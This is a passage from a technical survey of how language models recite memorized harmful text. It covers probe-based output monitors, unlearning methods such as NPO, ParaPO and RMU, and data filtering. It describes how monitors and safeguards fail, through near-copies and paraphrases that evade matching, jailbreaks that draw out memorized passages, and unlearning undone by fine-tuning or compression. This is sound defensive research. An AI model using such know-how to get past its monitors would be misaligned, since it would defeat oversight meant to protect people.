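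Labelling an output as recited takes some care, because average loss can be misleading. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted secret codes in a model's fine-tuning data and compared ways of measuring whether the model retained them. In one case, further training barely changed the average loss over the first 20 tokens, but exact recall fell from 100% to 88% because the damage was in a later token. In another, the average loss rose, but about 99% of the change was in the harmless words that introduced the code, and recall was still perfect. They recommend measuring loss over the whole secret, checking whether the model produces it, and including decoys that the model never trained on.

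A tester could also mistake ordinary prediction for recitation, because a model can complete some easy passages without having memorized them. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) looks for tokens that are hard to predict without memorization, using a smaller model that is likely to have memorized less. A tester could use the same method to select recited passages with several of these tokens, for example in unusual names or odd turns of phrase.

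The most controlled comparison would reuse the crossed experiment's two copies of a model, which have memorized different passages. Activations don't depend on who wrote the text, so the tester could feed every passage to both copies and compare the probe's scores. The words would be identical, so any consistent difference would come from memorization. A test on text the models composed themselves would still be needed, because that text may differ in style from the inserted passages.

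The harmless groups again provide a baseline. Suppose the probe's average score falls from 3 for composed harm to 1 for recited harm, and from −2 for harmless composition to −3 for harmless recitation. Then half of the drop for harmful text comes from recitation in general, and the other half is specific to harm. The developer could correct for the general half by using a lower threshold for recited text. Harmless items should include news reports and scholarship that quote the same tracts, or a probe that reacts to every mention of the topic will look better than it is.

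The tester should also record the probe's score after 10, 50 and 200 tokens of output, because a probe that detects a weapons manual only after 200 tokens may be too late to prevent much of the harm. Some recitations should start from a bland title and others from an openly hostile sentence. A text-only classifier should score the same outputs, and if it detects recited harm just as well, reading the activations adds nothing.

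### Combining a harm probe with a recitation probe

Recited text is usually harmless, so a recitation probe can't identify harmful output by itself. A monitor that blocked everything flagged by either the harm probe or the recitation probe would block software licences and Bible verses. Blocking only what both probes flagged would let through harmful text that the model composed itself.

It would make more sense to use the recitation probe to decide which outputs get a slower check. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, an output with a low harm score gets no further check. If the recitation probe flagged such an output, the system could still send it to a language model to judge. The developer could also compare the output with a list of known extremist documents and weapons manuals, allowing for small changes in wording, since Ippolito and colleagues showed that near-copies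 easily get past an exact match.

In the same invented example, suppose the recitation probe flags 90% of recited outputs, and the slower check identifies 80% of the harmful ones it receives. If the two probes' errors are unrelated, the monitor would catch about 43 of the 60 recited outputs that the harm probe missed (60 × 0.9 × 0.8). Detection of recited harm would rise from 40% to 83%, and overall detection from 89.5% to 93.8%.

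If 1% of a million harmless outputs contained recited text, the recitation probe would send about 9,000 of those 10,000 to the slower check. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would send another 9,900, for a total of nearly 2% of all outputs. Checking these would cost less than running a comparable language model on every exchange, which Kramár and colleagues say could double the cost of the service.

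However, the two probes' errors may be related. Lightly rewording a passage could weaken both signals, because the recitation probe would have less memorized text to detect and the harm probe might lose the trigger words it relied on. If the recitation probe flagged only half of the passages that the harm probe missed, the monitor would recover 24 of them instead of 43. A developer would have to measure how often the two probes fail on the same passages, because that can't be calculated from each probe's accuracy alone.

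## What remains after a memorized passage is unlearned

A developer who knows which harmful passages a model has memorized can try to remove them instead of relying on a monitor to catch them. The surest way is to delete the passages from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs too much for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper method that changes the trained model, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never seen the passages. The experiments described here used news articles, novels, web text, software licences and invented secrets, so extending their results to harmful passages is an inference.

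### How unlearning changes the weights

Unlearning usually requires two collections of text: a forget set, and a retain set on which the model should perform as well as before. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum:

total loss = λ × forget loss + retain loss

Training lowers the sum of the retain loss and the forget loss, with the forget loss weighted by λ. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set.

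The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which raises the quantity that ordinary training lowers: −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. The developer runs the passage to be forgotten through the model, calculates how each weight would have to change to make the passage more probable, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Repeating this makes the passage steadily less probable.

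*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) describes two problems with unlearning a passage by lowering its log-probability, log p. At first the model barely changes, because it predicts memorized tokens with near certainty, which makes the gradients tiny. Later the gradients grow out of control. Since log p has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it after the passage is gone, which can ruin the model.

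Negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses the second problem. It adapts preference training (DPO) by treating forget passages as rejected answers and leaving out the preferred ones. If r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, NPO scales each gradient-ascent step in proportion to:

w = rᵝ / (rᵝ + 1)

At the start, r is 1 and w is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and the probability of each of a passage's 50 tokens has fallen to 0.4 times its starting value. Then r is about 10⁻²⁰, and rᵝ and w are both about 0.01, so w is a fiftieth of what it was at the start. NPO therefore nearly stops lowering a passage's probability once the passage has become very improbable.

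Other methods give the model something to imitate on the forget set, such as the answer "I do not know". Zare Zade and colleagues report that both approaches often make a model write gibberish when prompted with forgotten material, which reveals that the material was unlearned. They instead train the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the earlier tokens. Flattening the attention made factual words much harder to predict than words such as "the". This fits the evidence that recitation depends on a few distinctive tokens in the prefix, although the test used questions about invented authors.

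### Reciting an article and knowing its contents

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), a benchmark from 2024, scores two kinds of memory separately:

- **Verbatim memorization:** the tester gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the true one.
- **Knowledge memorization:** the tester asks questions about facts in the text and compares the model's answers with the correct ones.

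Both scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The verbatim score therefore counts partial matches, unlike an exact-match test.

MUSE-News uses BBC articles collected after the release of Llama 2, divided at random into a forget set and a retain set. Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on both sets. The benchmark also includes scores for a comparison model that never trained on the forget set.

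Klochkov tested several unlearning methods on this benchmark. His own method, mean teacher, keeps a second copy of the model that slowly follows the first. It penalizes the model for departing from that copy on ordinary web text. Under certain conditions, this method approximates training that favours low-curvature directions. He uses those directions to protect the model's other abilities, whereas the curvature edit removes them to stop recitation. The table includes two versions of mean teacher, which measure the departure differently. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

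| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| Never trained on forget set | 21.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | not reported |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| Imitating a smaller model | 21.3 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 40.5 |
| Mean teacher, version 1 | 14.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
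| Mean teacher, version 2 | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| Mean teacher, version 2, longer run | 8.5 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

The gap between verbatim recall and knowledge is clearest in the model trained to imitate a smaller one, TinyLlama. Its verbatim score fell to about the level of a model that had never seen the articles, but it answered questions about them as well as before. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced the verbatim score to zero but removed only about 40% of the knowledge the model had gained from the articles.

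A model can score zero without having forgotten the article. A model that had never seen the article would still share some words with it just by writing something plausible, which is why the comparison model scores 21.8. In one example, the NPO model continued an article with a row of asterisks, yet it correctly named the three nuclear power plants that Germany had just shut down. Klochkov chose the examples for illustration, so they do not show how often this happens.

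The gap also depends partly on when he stopped training. He ended most runs once the verbatim score fell to 21.8 or below, regardless of the knowledge score. The longer run lowered the knowledge score to 24.8, but it also cut the MMLU score to 19.5, which is below chance for four-choice questions. No method removed knowledge while leaving recitation intact, so the results do not show a double dissociation.

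#### Knowledge that returned without recitation

Klochkov then fine-tuned an unlearned model on Magpie, a collection of general instructions and answers that is unlikely to contain the news articles.

| Measure | After unlearning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, forget set | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge, forget set | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Knowledge, retain set | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| MMLU | 33.2 | 40.8 |

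On a scale where the comparison model has 0% of the knowledge gained from the articles and the original model has 100%, the unlearned model had 23%, and instruction tuning raised this to 80%. The instruction data is very unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts, so they must have survived in its weights. The model's verbatim score stayed below the comparison model's throughout.

The higher MMLU score suggests that some of the recovery came from a general improvement in answering questions. That cannot explain most of it, because the model answered questions about the retained articles nearly as well before the tuning as after. This is some evidence that a model can lose the ability to recite a text but keep most of the facts in it. BalancedSubnet is further evidence, since it also removed most recitation and barely affected factual recall.

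However, instruction tuning gives a model practice in answering questions, not in continuing articles, so it may have favoured the knowledge test. It can also suppress recitation. *ParaPO* reports that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 33.4% of web passages before instruction tuning and 22.1% after it. So the unlearned model might have regained some ability to recite the news articles without showing it. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated news articles would be a better test.

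The result also comes from one model and one unlearning method, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. In the main experiment, the knowledge score for version 2 had a standard deviation of 6.2 over three runs. The starting scores are puzzling because they are much closer to those of the shorter run, although Klochkov describes the starting model as the one from the longer run.

The same gap does not appear in MUSE-Books, the other half of the benchmark, whose forget set is four *Harry Potter* novels. Version 1 of mean teacher reduced the verbatim score from 99.8 to 1.5 and the knowledge score from 59.4 to 22.0, below the 28.9 of a model never trained on the novels. Klochkov reports no recovery test for the books.

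If the MUSE-News result holds for hazardous text, a model might stop reciting a weapons manual after unlearning but still answer questions about the quantities and steps in it. The surviving knowledge would be less worrying for toxic text, since it can be useful for a model to explain what an extremist tract argues. Neither MUSE score measures whether a model can write new abuse.

### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

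The unlearning methods that Klochkov tested need a list of texts to forget. *ParaPO*, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, aims to make a model recite less of everything:

1. The researchers gave a model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the originals.
2. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrased each passage.
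4. They trained the first model with DPO, using the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(paraphrase)/p₀(paraphrase)) − log(p(original)/p₀(original))])

Here p is a text's current probability, p₀ is its probability before this training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original.

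The table compares ParaPO with two other methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The web and book columns give the percentage of passages for which the model's continuation overlapped the original by more than half. The creative writing column gives the percentage of long word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. The quotation column shows how often the model could supply the opening of a public-domain book or poem when asked for it by title.

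| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 58.0 |
| NPO on books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 52.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

NPO stopped the model from reciting the books in its forget set but had little effect on recitation of web text and none on recitation in creative writing. ParaPO reduced recitation in all three, even though it trained only on web passages. Most of the reduction came from the preference for paraphrases, since ordinary training on the same paraphrases achieved much less. Using memorized passages also mattered, because with random web passages the book score fell only to 12.6.

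ParaPO also removed almost all of the model's ability to quote famous texts on request. To preserve that ability, the researchers applied a variant of the method to Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model. They added a line at the start of the prompt that permitted or forbade copying. When the line permitted copying, they reversed the preference so that the model learned to favour the original text. They also mixed in general preference data.

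The resulting model reproduced 16.1% of web passages when the prompt permitted copying and 7.6% when it did not. It supplied 27.5% of the quotations with permission, almost as many as before the training, and 10.5% without permission. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must still have stored the passages when it was not reciting them, as the researchers also conclude.

ParaPO also reduced long copied sequences much more than short ones. The researchers suggest that the model may start to recite a passage and then depart from it. If so, a prefix could still lead the model to begin a harmful passage and then give the same content in different words.

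A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, and the meaning is usually what makes a text harmful. Reworded weapons instructions are still usable, and reworded insults are still abusive. If ParaPO were applied to a memorized tract, the model could stop reciting it but express the same harmful content in new words, which would be harder to catch by comparing outputs with a list of known texts. A developer could use a refusal as the preferred text instead, but a jailbreak might then bring out the memorized passage, as happened with novels.

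### Correcting activations during recitation

The method in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is writing. At one layer, a probe direction u measures how strongly the activation vector h resembles those at positions where training on a passage made the next token much more probable. If the response exceeds a threshold ε, the method makes a correction along a second direction, v:

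h′ = h − β(u·h)v, if |u·h| > ε

β sets the strength of the correction. The researchers calculate u and v beforehand from activations and gradients, choosing them so that the correction lowers the probability of memorized tokens. Below the threshold, h does not change.

The correction suppressed most recitation in Pythia 6.9B, but it raised perplexity on other text from 19.46 to 29.15, an increase of about 50%. The side effects can be larger in a fine-tuned model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on invented personal records, with three copies of each, a strong correction reduced the share of records the model could recite in full from 77% to 1%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 61% to 22%.

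Stopping exact copies can also produce more near-copies. In Pythia 2.8B, a weak correction cut exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8% of passages, but the share of outputs that were close to the original in meaning without copying it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The strongest correction reduced exact copies to 4.6% and near-copies to 19.8%. The measure of similarity in meaning is rough, and some of the near-copies may be what any model would write after the same prefix. Still, if the original passage is harmful, a developer would have to check the text that the model writes in its place.

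The researchers state that their method does not remove information from the weights. Anyone who can run the model without the correction can make it recite the passage again. A company that keeps its weights private could apply the correction to every user's requests, but the correction would offer no protection once someone had downloaded the model.

### What a probe detects after unlearning

Unlearning studies usually test whether a model still produces the forgotten text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) tested whether the model's activations still distinguish that text from text it never memorized. Rupa and Andy trained a linear probe on several memorized passages, each paired with an unmemorized paraphrase, and tested it on a pair they had left out. They subtracted the probe's accuracy at telling two unmemorized paraphrases apart from this accuracy. The difference averaged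 35 percentage points across the layers of Pythia 70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral 7B.

Part of this difference does not come from memorization. On a slightly smaller set of passages, the trained Pythia 70M gave an average of 32 points, while a version with random weights, which could not have memorized anything, gave 19. The gap between the two models was larger in the last layer, where the trained model gave 24 points and the random one gave −4.

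The probe may also detect how predictable the text is, a problem it shares with Slonski's recitation probe. Rupa and Andy chose memorized passages to which the model assigned high probability and paraphrases to which it assigned low probability. One control, for example, changed a software licence from granting permission to denying it. In another test, where the memorized and control texts shared a prefix and had similar vocabulary, accuracy was only 59–73%.

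The direction that the probe uses also does not cause the model to recite. When Rupa and Andy removed it from one layer of Pythia 70M, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 to 16 points, but the model kept reciting, and its memorized tokens became at most 11% less probable on average. So even if a probe still detects a passage after unlearning, the model may be unable to recite it.

#### Edits that left the probe's accuracy unchanged

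In a controlled test, Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer with 810,496 weights to complete a sentence containing a secret. Editing a single attention head reduced the secret's probability from 1 to about 0.0001, but a probe still distinguished the secret from a control perfectly. This is weak evidence that the secret remained in the model, because with only one secret, a probe can succeed just by recognizing its tokens. Rupa and Andy call the probe in a similar test "saturated by construction".

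A second model, which had memorized nine secrets, gives better evidence because the researchers could test the probe on secrets it had not been trained on. They edited this model with MEMIT, the weight-editing method that Das and colleagues used on toxic completions. The model almost completely stopped producing the secrets, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%. They also trained the memorizing model to imitate one that had never memorized any fixed secret. The two then behaved almost identically, but the probe scored 92.2% on the imitator and at most 66.1% on the model it imitated. A model's activations can therefore still show signs of memorization after its output no longer does.

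#### A remedy aimed at the probe

Rupa and Andy's remedy, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to remove the difference that the probe relies on. At each chosen layer, it adds a penalty:

penalty = average of (w·(h memorized − h control))²

Here w is the probe's direction, which is recalculated during training because it shifts as the weights change. Another term in the loss preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. Since the penalty restricts only one direction per layer, most of each activation vector can still support other abilities.

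In Pythia 70M, the method made memorized tokens about 26 times less probable on average and raised perplexity on other text from 191 to 216. Gradient ascent suppressed the passages far more but raised perplexity to 10,199, effectively destroying the model. NPO raised perplexity to 491.

The method worked less well at hiding the passages from a probe. A new probe, trained after the alignment, misclassified every held-out passage in the last layer. Reversing the probe's answers would give 100% accuracy, so its 0% accuracy is not evidence of complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

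Rupa and Andy also tried a version that applies the penalty to activations averaged over the whole passage. This reduced a new linear probe's score to 54.8% in one middle layer, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 78.9% there, and the linear probe reached 92.9% in the last layer. High scores are hard to interpret with so few passages. When they shuffled the labels, the best of five layers still reached about 92.9% in one trial in 20. The remedy clearly suppresses recitation in this small model, but it is uncertain how much of the memory remains.

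### How quickly a passage returns

Anyone who has a model's weights and a copy of the unlearned text can train the model on that text again. Rupa and Andy did this with their tiny transformer after editing different parts of it. The probability of the memorized secret rose above 0.90 within one to three training steps, and they conclude that none of the edits made the secret hard to restore.

However, the step counts are hard to interpret. The unedited model already knew the secret, yet it is listed as needing two steps, about as many as the edited ones. The comparison also lacks a model that never learned the secret. A model this small might learn any short sentence in a few steps, so the secret's quick return does not show how much of the original memory was left.

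After 50 steps of training on background text that did not contain the secret, however, the edited model still assigned the secret a probability below 0.003. Klochkov's unlearned model likewise regained little of its ability to recite the articles when trained on unrelated instruction data, even though its knowledge of them returned. At least in these two cases, recitation may be harder to restore by accident than knowledge. But Klochkov cites earlier studies that restored forgotten material by fine-tuning on part of the forget set or by storing the weights with less numerical precision.

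How a model memorized a passage may also matter. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia 70M until it had memorized a new string, then tested it with a probe trained on passages memorized in pretraining. The probe did no better than chance on the new string in almost every layer. This result comes from one small model, but MUSE-News also relies on articles that a model memorized through fine-tuning. For extremist text, a more relevant test would be to unlearn a tract that the model memorized in pretraining, then compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly it learns a similar tract it has never seen.

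## Whether removing hazardous knowledge also removes recitation

A developer needs a copy of a passage to make a model unlearn it. Developers who want a model to know nothing useful about bioweapons rarely have a list of the passages the model has memorized, so they try to remove the whole subject. This might also stop the model from reciting documents about the subject. But researchers have mostly judged success by asking the model questions, which does not show whether it would still recite a document when given the first lines.

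### Scrambling activations on a subject

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a standard method for removing a subject. It trains the weights so that text on the subject produces useless activations. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a loss with two parts, which can be written as:

loss = average of ‖h hazardous − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h ordinary − h₀‖²

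Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c sets how far training pushes h along u. h₀ is the original model's activation vector for the same ordinary text, and α sets how strongly training preserves the model's activations on that text.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the random target c·u is (0, 5). A hazardous token with activation (3, 1) has a squared distance of 3² + 4² = 25 from the target. Training shrinks this distance for every hazardous token, so later layers receive nearly the same vector each time and have little information to use.

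If RMU works as intended, it should also disrupt recitation. Huang and colleagues found that memorized tokens often depend on activations in the middle layers, and RMU would overwrite those activations once the input was recognizably about pathogens. A prefix containing only a title and an author's name might leave them intact, so the model could recite an opening sentence or two before the text contained enough hazardous vocabulary. Both predictions are inferences from how RMU works.

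### Choosing an answer and continuing a passage

The usual test of RMU is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues also introduced. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25% on average. They cover fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge, such as which viral vectors work in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

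A model answers a WMDP question by ranking four options, whereas reciting a 50-token suffix requires it to produce the right token 50 times in a row. It can recite the passage without recognizing that it answers a question. A model's WMDP score can fall because it has lost a fact, because it can no longer use that fact to answer multiple-choice questions, or because the question's vocabulary disrupts its activations. Only some of these changes would affect recitation.

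The score is also easy to inflate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer.

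The two versions ranked safeguards differently. Filtering the training data worked better when models could not see the options, while circuit breaking, which trains activations on hazardous text to point at right angles to their original direction, worked better on multiple choice. If results can change with how the same facts are tested, a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what a model will do when continuing a document.

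### The same methods on biosecurity and *Harry Potter*

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write the forget set. They applied the same three unlearning methods, including RMU, to biosecurity, cybersecurity and the *Harry Potter* novels. Given only the name of a subject, GPT-4o mini wrote thousands of short textbook chapters about it, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. They compared these with expert-collected documents or, for *Harry Potter*, with excerpts from the novels.

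The table shows results for RMU on Llama 3 8B. The last column is the average percentage change across tests of arithmetic, trivia and academic subjects.

| Subject | Forget set | Multiple-choice score before | Score after | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Expert collection | 71.0% | 27.8% | −4.2% |
| Biosecurity | Generated textbook | 71.0% | 49.2% | +0.3% |
| *Harry Potter* | Excerpts | 75.6% | 36.8% | −33.9% |
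| *Harry Potter* | Generated textbook | 75.6% | 26.2% | −2.4% |

Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure forgetting of the novels too, although recitation would have been easy to test because the novels' text is known and some models have memorized long stretches of it. They also chose each method's settings by weighing the drop in multiple-choice score against the loss of general ability, so the procedure did not favour settings that stopped recitation.

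The omission is more interesting because the generated textbook described the novels in GPT-4o mini's words, so the unlearning probably involved few of the original sentences. Unlearning still brought the score almost down to chance. RMU may have scrambled everything connected with *Harry Potter*, including the cues for recitation, or the model may still be able to continue the first chapter even though it can no longer answer questions about Hogwarts.

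The second outcome, in which a model loses the facts but keeps recitation, would matter a great deal because it would supply the other half of a double dissociation. Klochkov found the first half on news articles, where a model could lose recitation and keep the facts. Giving the unlearned models a few dozen prefixes from the novels would be an easy way to look for the second.

### Removing harmful behaviour in general

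Some developers want to remove harmful answers on every subject, which makes a complete forget set even harder to write. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples stopped Llama 3.2 1B from answering plain harmful questions. With a jailbreak added, the model still answered 21.0% of one set of questions and 22.9% of another. Like a jailbreak prompt, the opening of a memorized document differs from the questions in the forget set, so this kind of unlearning may not prevent recitation either.

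Sasaki and colleagues instead specify only what the model should keep, such as medical knowledge. They let the model generate text freely and train it to give every possible next token the same probability on that text, while also training it on medical instructions. Jailbreaks then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on each of four models. When the model's predictions are close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal so the user doesn't see gibberish.

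A model with uniform predictions cannot recite, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would give each correct token a probability of 0.00001. It is not known whether the prefix of a memorized document produces uniform predictions. A toxin manual written like a medical text, for example, might resemble the material the model was trained to keep. The method also removes most harmless abilities outside the chosen field, so its inventors recommend it for specialized systems rather than general assistants.

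### Whether unlearning survives compression

Developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values on a given scale. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this undoes unlearning because rounding erases the small changes unlearning makes to the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning typically changes a weight by around 0.000001, while the narrowest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084.

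If the original weights are spread evenly across the gaps between rounded values, rounding would preserve the average change but add a lot of noise. A change of 0.000001 would carry about one weight in 840 over a rounding boundary, and each of those weights would then move by a whole gap.

Their measurements also show less recovery than the claim suggests. They tested six existing methods, not including RMU, on two models and three WMDP subjects. Compression raised the score by five points or more in only four of the 36 combinations. The largest rise, 13.3 points, was on cybersecurity questions in Qwen3 8B. For Llama with gradient ascent, the biology score rose from 26.0% to 31.0%, but the score on general academic questions had already fallen from 60.3% to 23.5%. With other methods, scores rose little under compression, in some cases because the method had barely changed the model. The researchers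 cite an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83%, so compression can restore more than it did here.

They also ran an open-ended test of memorized *Harry Potter* text, which comes closer to recitation. Llama scored 36.5 before unlearning and 0 to 18.7 after, depending on the method. Compression then raised the score by at most 1.1 points. In this one model, compression restored answers to some multiple-choice questions more than it did the memorized text.

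Sadhu and colleagues propose restricting unlearning to the MLP layers most involved in the forgotten answers and enlarging every change there to the width of the gap between the values that compressed weights can take. With this method, Llama's biology score fell further after compression, from 43.0% to 39.0%. The forgetting therefore survived compression, but it was incomplete, since 39.0% is still well above chance.

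### Distillation as a defence against relearning

Fine-tuning is a more serious threat than compression for models with public weights. Lee and colleagues showed that a model's outputs reveal little about its vulnerability to fine-tuning. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an ideal comparison model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their predictions were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster, so its weights must have retained something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

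A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same imitation task, relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal one. This suggests a remedy: unlearn the subject, then use the unlearned model as a teacher for a fresh copy. The process of training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. Because starting afresh is expensive, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

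new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. More damage slowed relearning, and repair required more computation. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation used for retraining.

The results on WMDP were weaker. Distillation made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning after both RMU and another method, but lowered its score on general academic questions by an average of 4.88 points. Some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

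Distillation would not necessarily remove recitation. If the teacher passes WMDP but still assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a memorized manual, and the distillation text includes that manual, the student will learn those probabilities. A developer would need to check that the teacher no longer recites the manual before distilling it. Distillation addresses relearning, but Lee and colleagues did not present it as a fix for unlearning that fails under 4-bit compression.

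### Filtering the training data

A model has nothing to unlearn if the hazardous documents never enter its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test this. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. This clears more than 90% of them.
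2. A small classifier reads the rest and rejects those that appear to contain the targeted knowledge.

The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models scored around chance on the biology questions when the options were not presented together, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

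Filtering also held up better than safeguards added later. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted how many tokens it needed to predict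 such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method, model with about 1 billion weights | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

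The advantage grew with model size, starting at about 3 times for the model with 113 million weights. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and anyone able to fine-tune a model could train on that many. RMU added little, further evidence that unlearning after training is easy to reverse.

The filtered model here lost its resistance after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted hundreds of millions. The tests differ enough to explain much of this gap. A model can improve its average prediction of medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering questions requires particular facts. Neither test measures whether a model can recite a particular document.

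### What filtering should stop

If filtering removes a document along with every close copy and long excerpt, the model should be unable to recite it. This is the firmest prediction about recitation in this area. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that deleting only the exact copies is not enough to prevent recitation.

Filters are likely to miss copies in groups, because a filter that treats identical text the same way will keep either every identical copy of a document or none. If it wrongly keeps a manual that 200 websites host, the model will train on all 200 copies and may well memorize it. Excerpts can also get through inside documents about something else, such as a long news article that quotes a paragraph with only one term from the blocklist. A single excerpt is less worrying, since Huang and colleagues found that one exposure rarely produced much recitation.

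Suppression during pretraining may not work on documents that the classifier misses. Glarou and Jaggi point out that such a document stays in the ordinary training data and is absent from the set used for gradient ascent. Suppression can counteract its effect only by generalizing from other documents.

Composition is harder to prevent than recitation because a model could learn the separate facts behind a hazardous procedure from ordinary chemistry and biology texts and combine them itself. It can also use facts that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models paper abstracts and asked questions about them, the models answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested still worked when the models were first fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

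The gap between recitation and composition should be even wider for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other projects that filtered toxic text from training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents but fails for tendencies, such as abusiveness, that need no precise knowledge. If they are right, a model trained without extremist tracts could still write new abuse, even though it could not recite a tract.

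### A four-part evaluation

To find out whether removing a subject removes recitation, researchers would have to measure both, along with the abilities in between, before and after the same intervention:

- Recitation: the tester runs a near-verbatim extraction test on known documents, with prefixes that range from bland titles to stretches from the middle of the text.
- Paraphrase: the tester asks for the document's content in different words and counts how many of its steps and quantities are correct.
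- Question answering: the tester asks about individual facts, partly without answer options, so that a model cannot score well by guessing.
- New composition: the tester sets a task that no training document covers but that the facts in the documents make possible, then checks the answer for copied text.

Zhu et al. and O'Brien et al. focused mainly on questions, Glarou and Jaggi on average loss, and Sasaki et al. on answers to harmful requests. Sadhu et al. tested recall of text, but on a different subject from their hazardous questions. None of these studies reports all four measures for the same documents in its main results.

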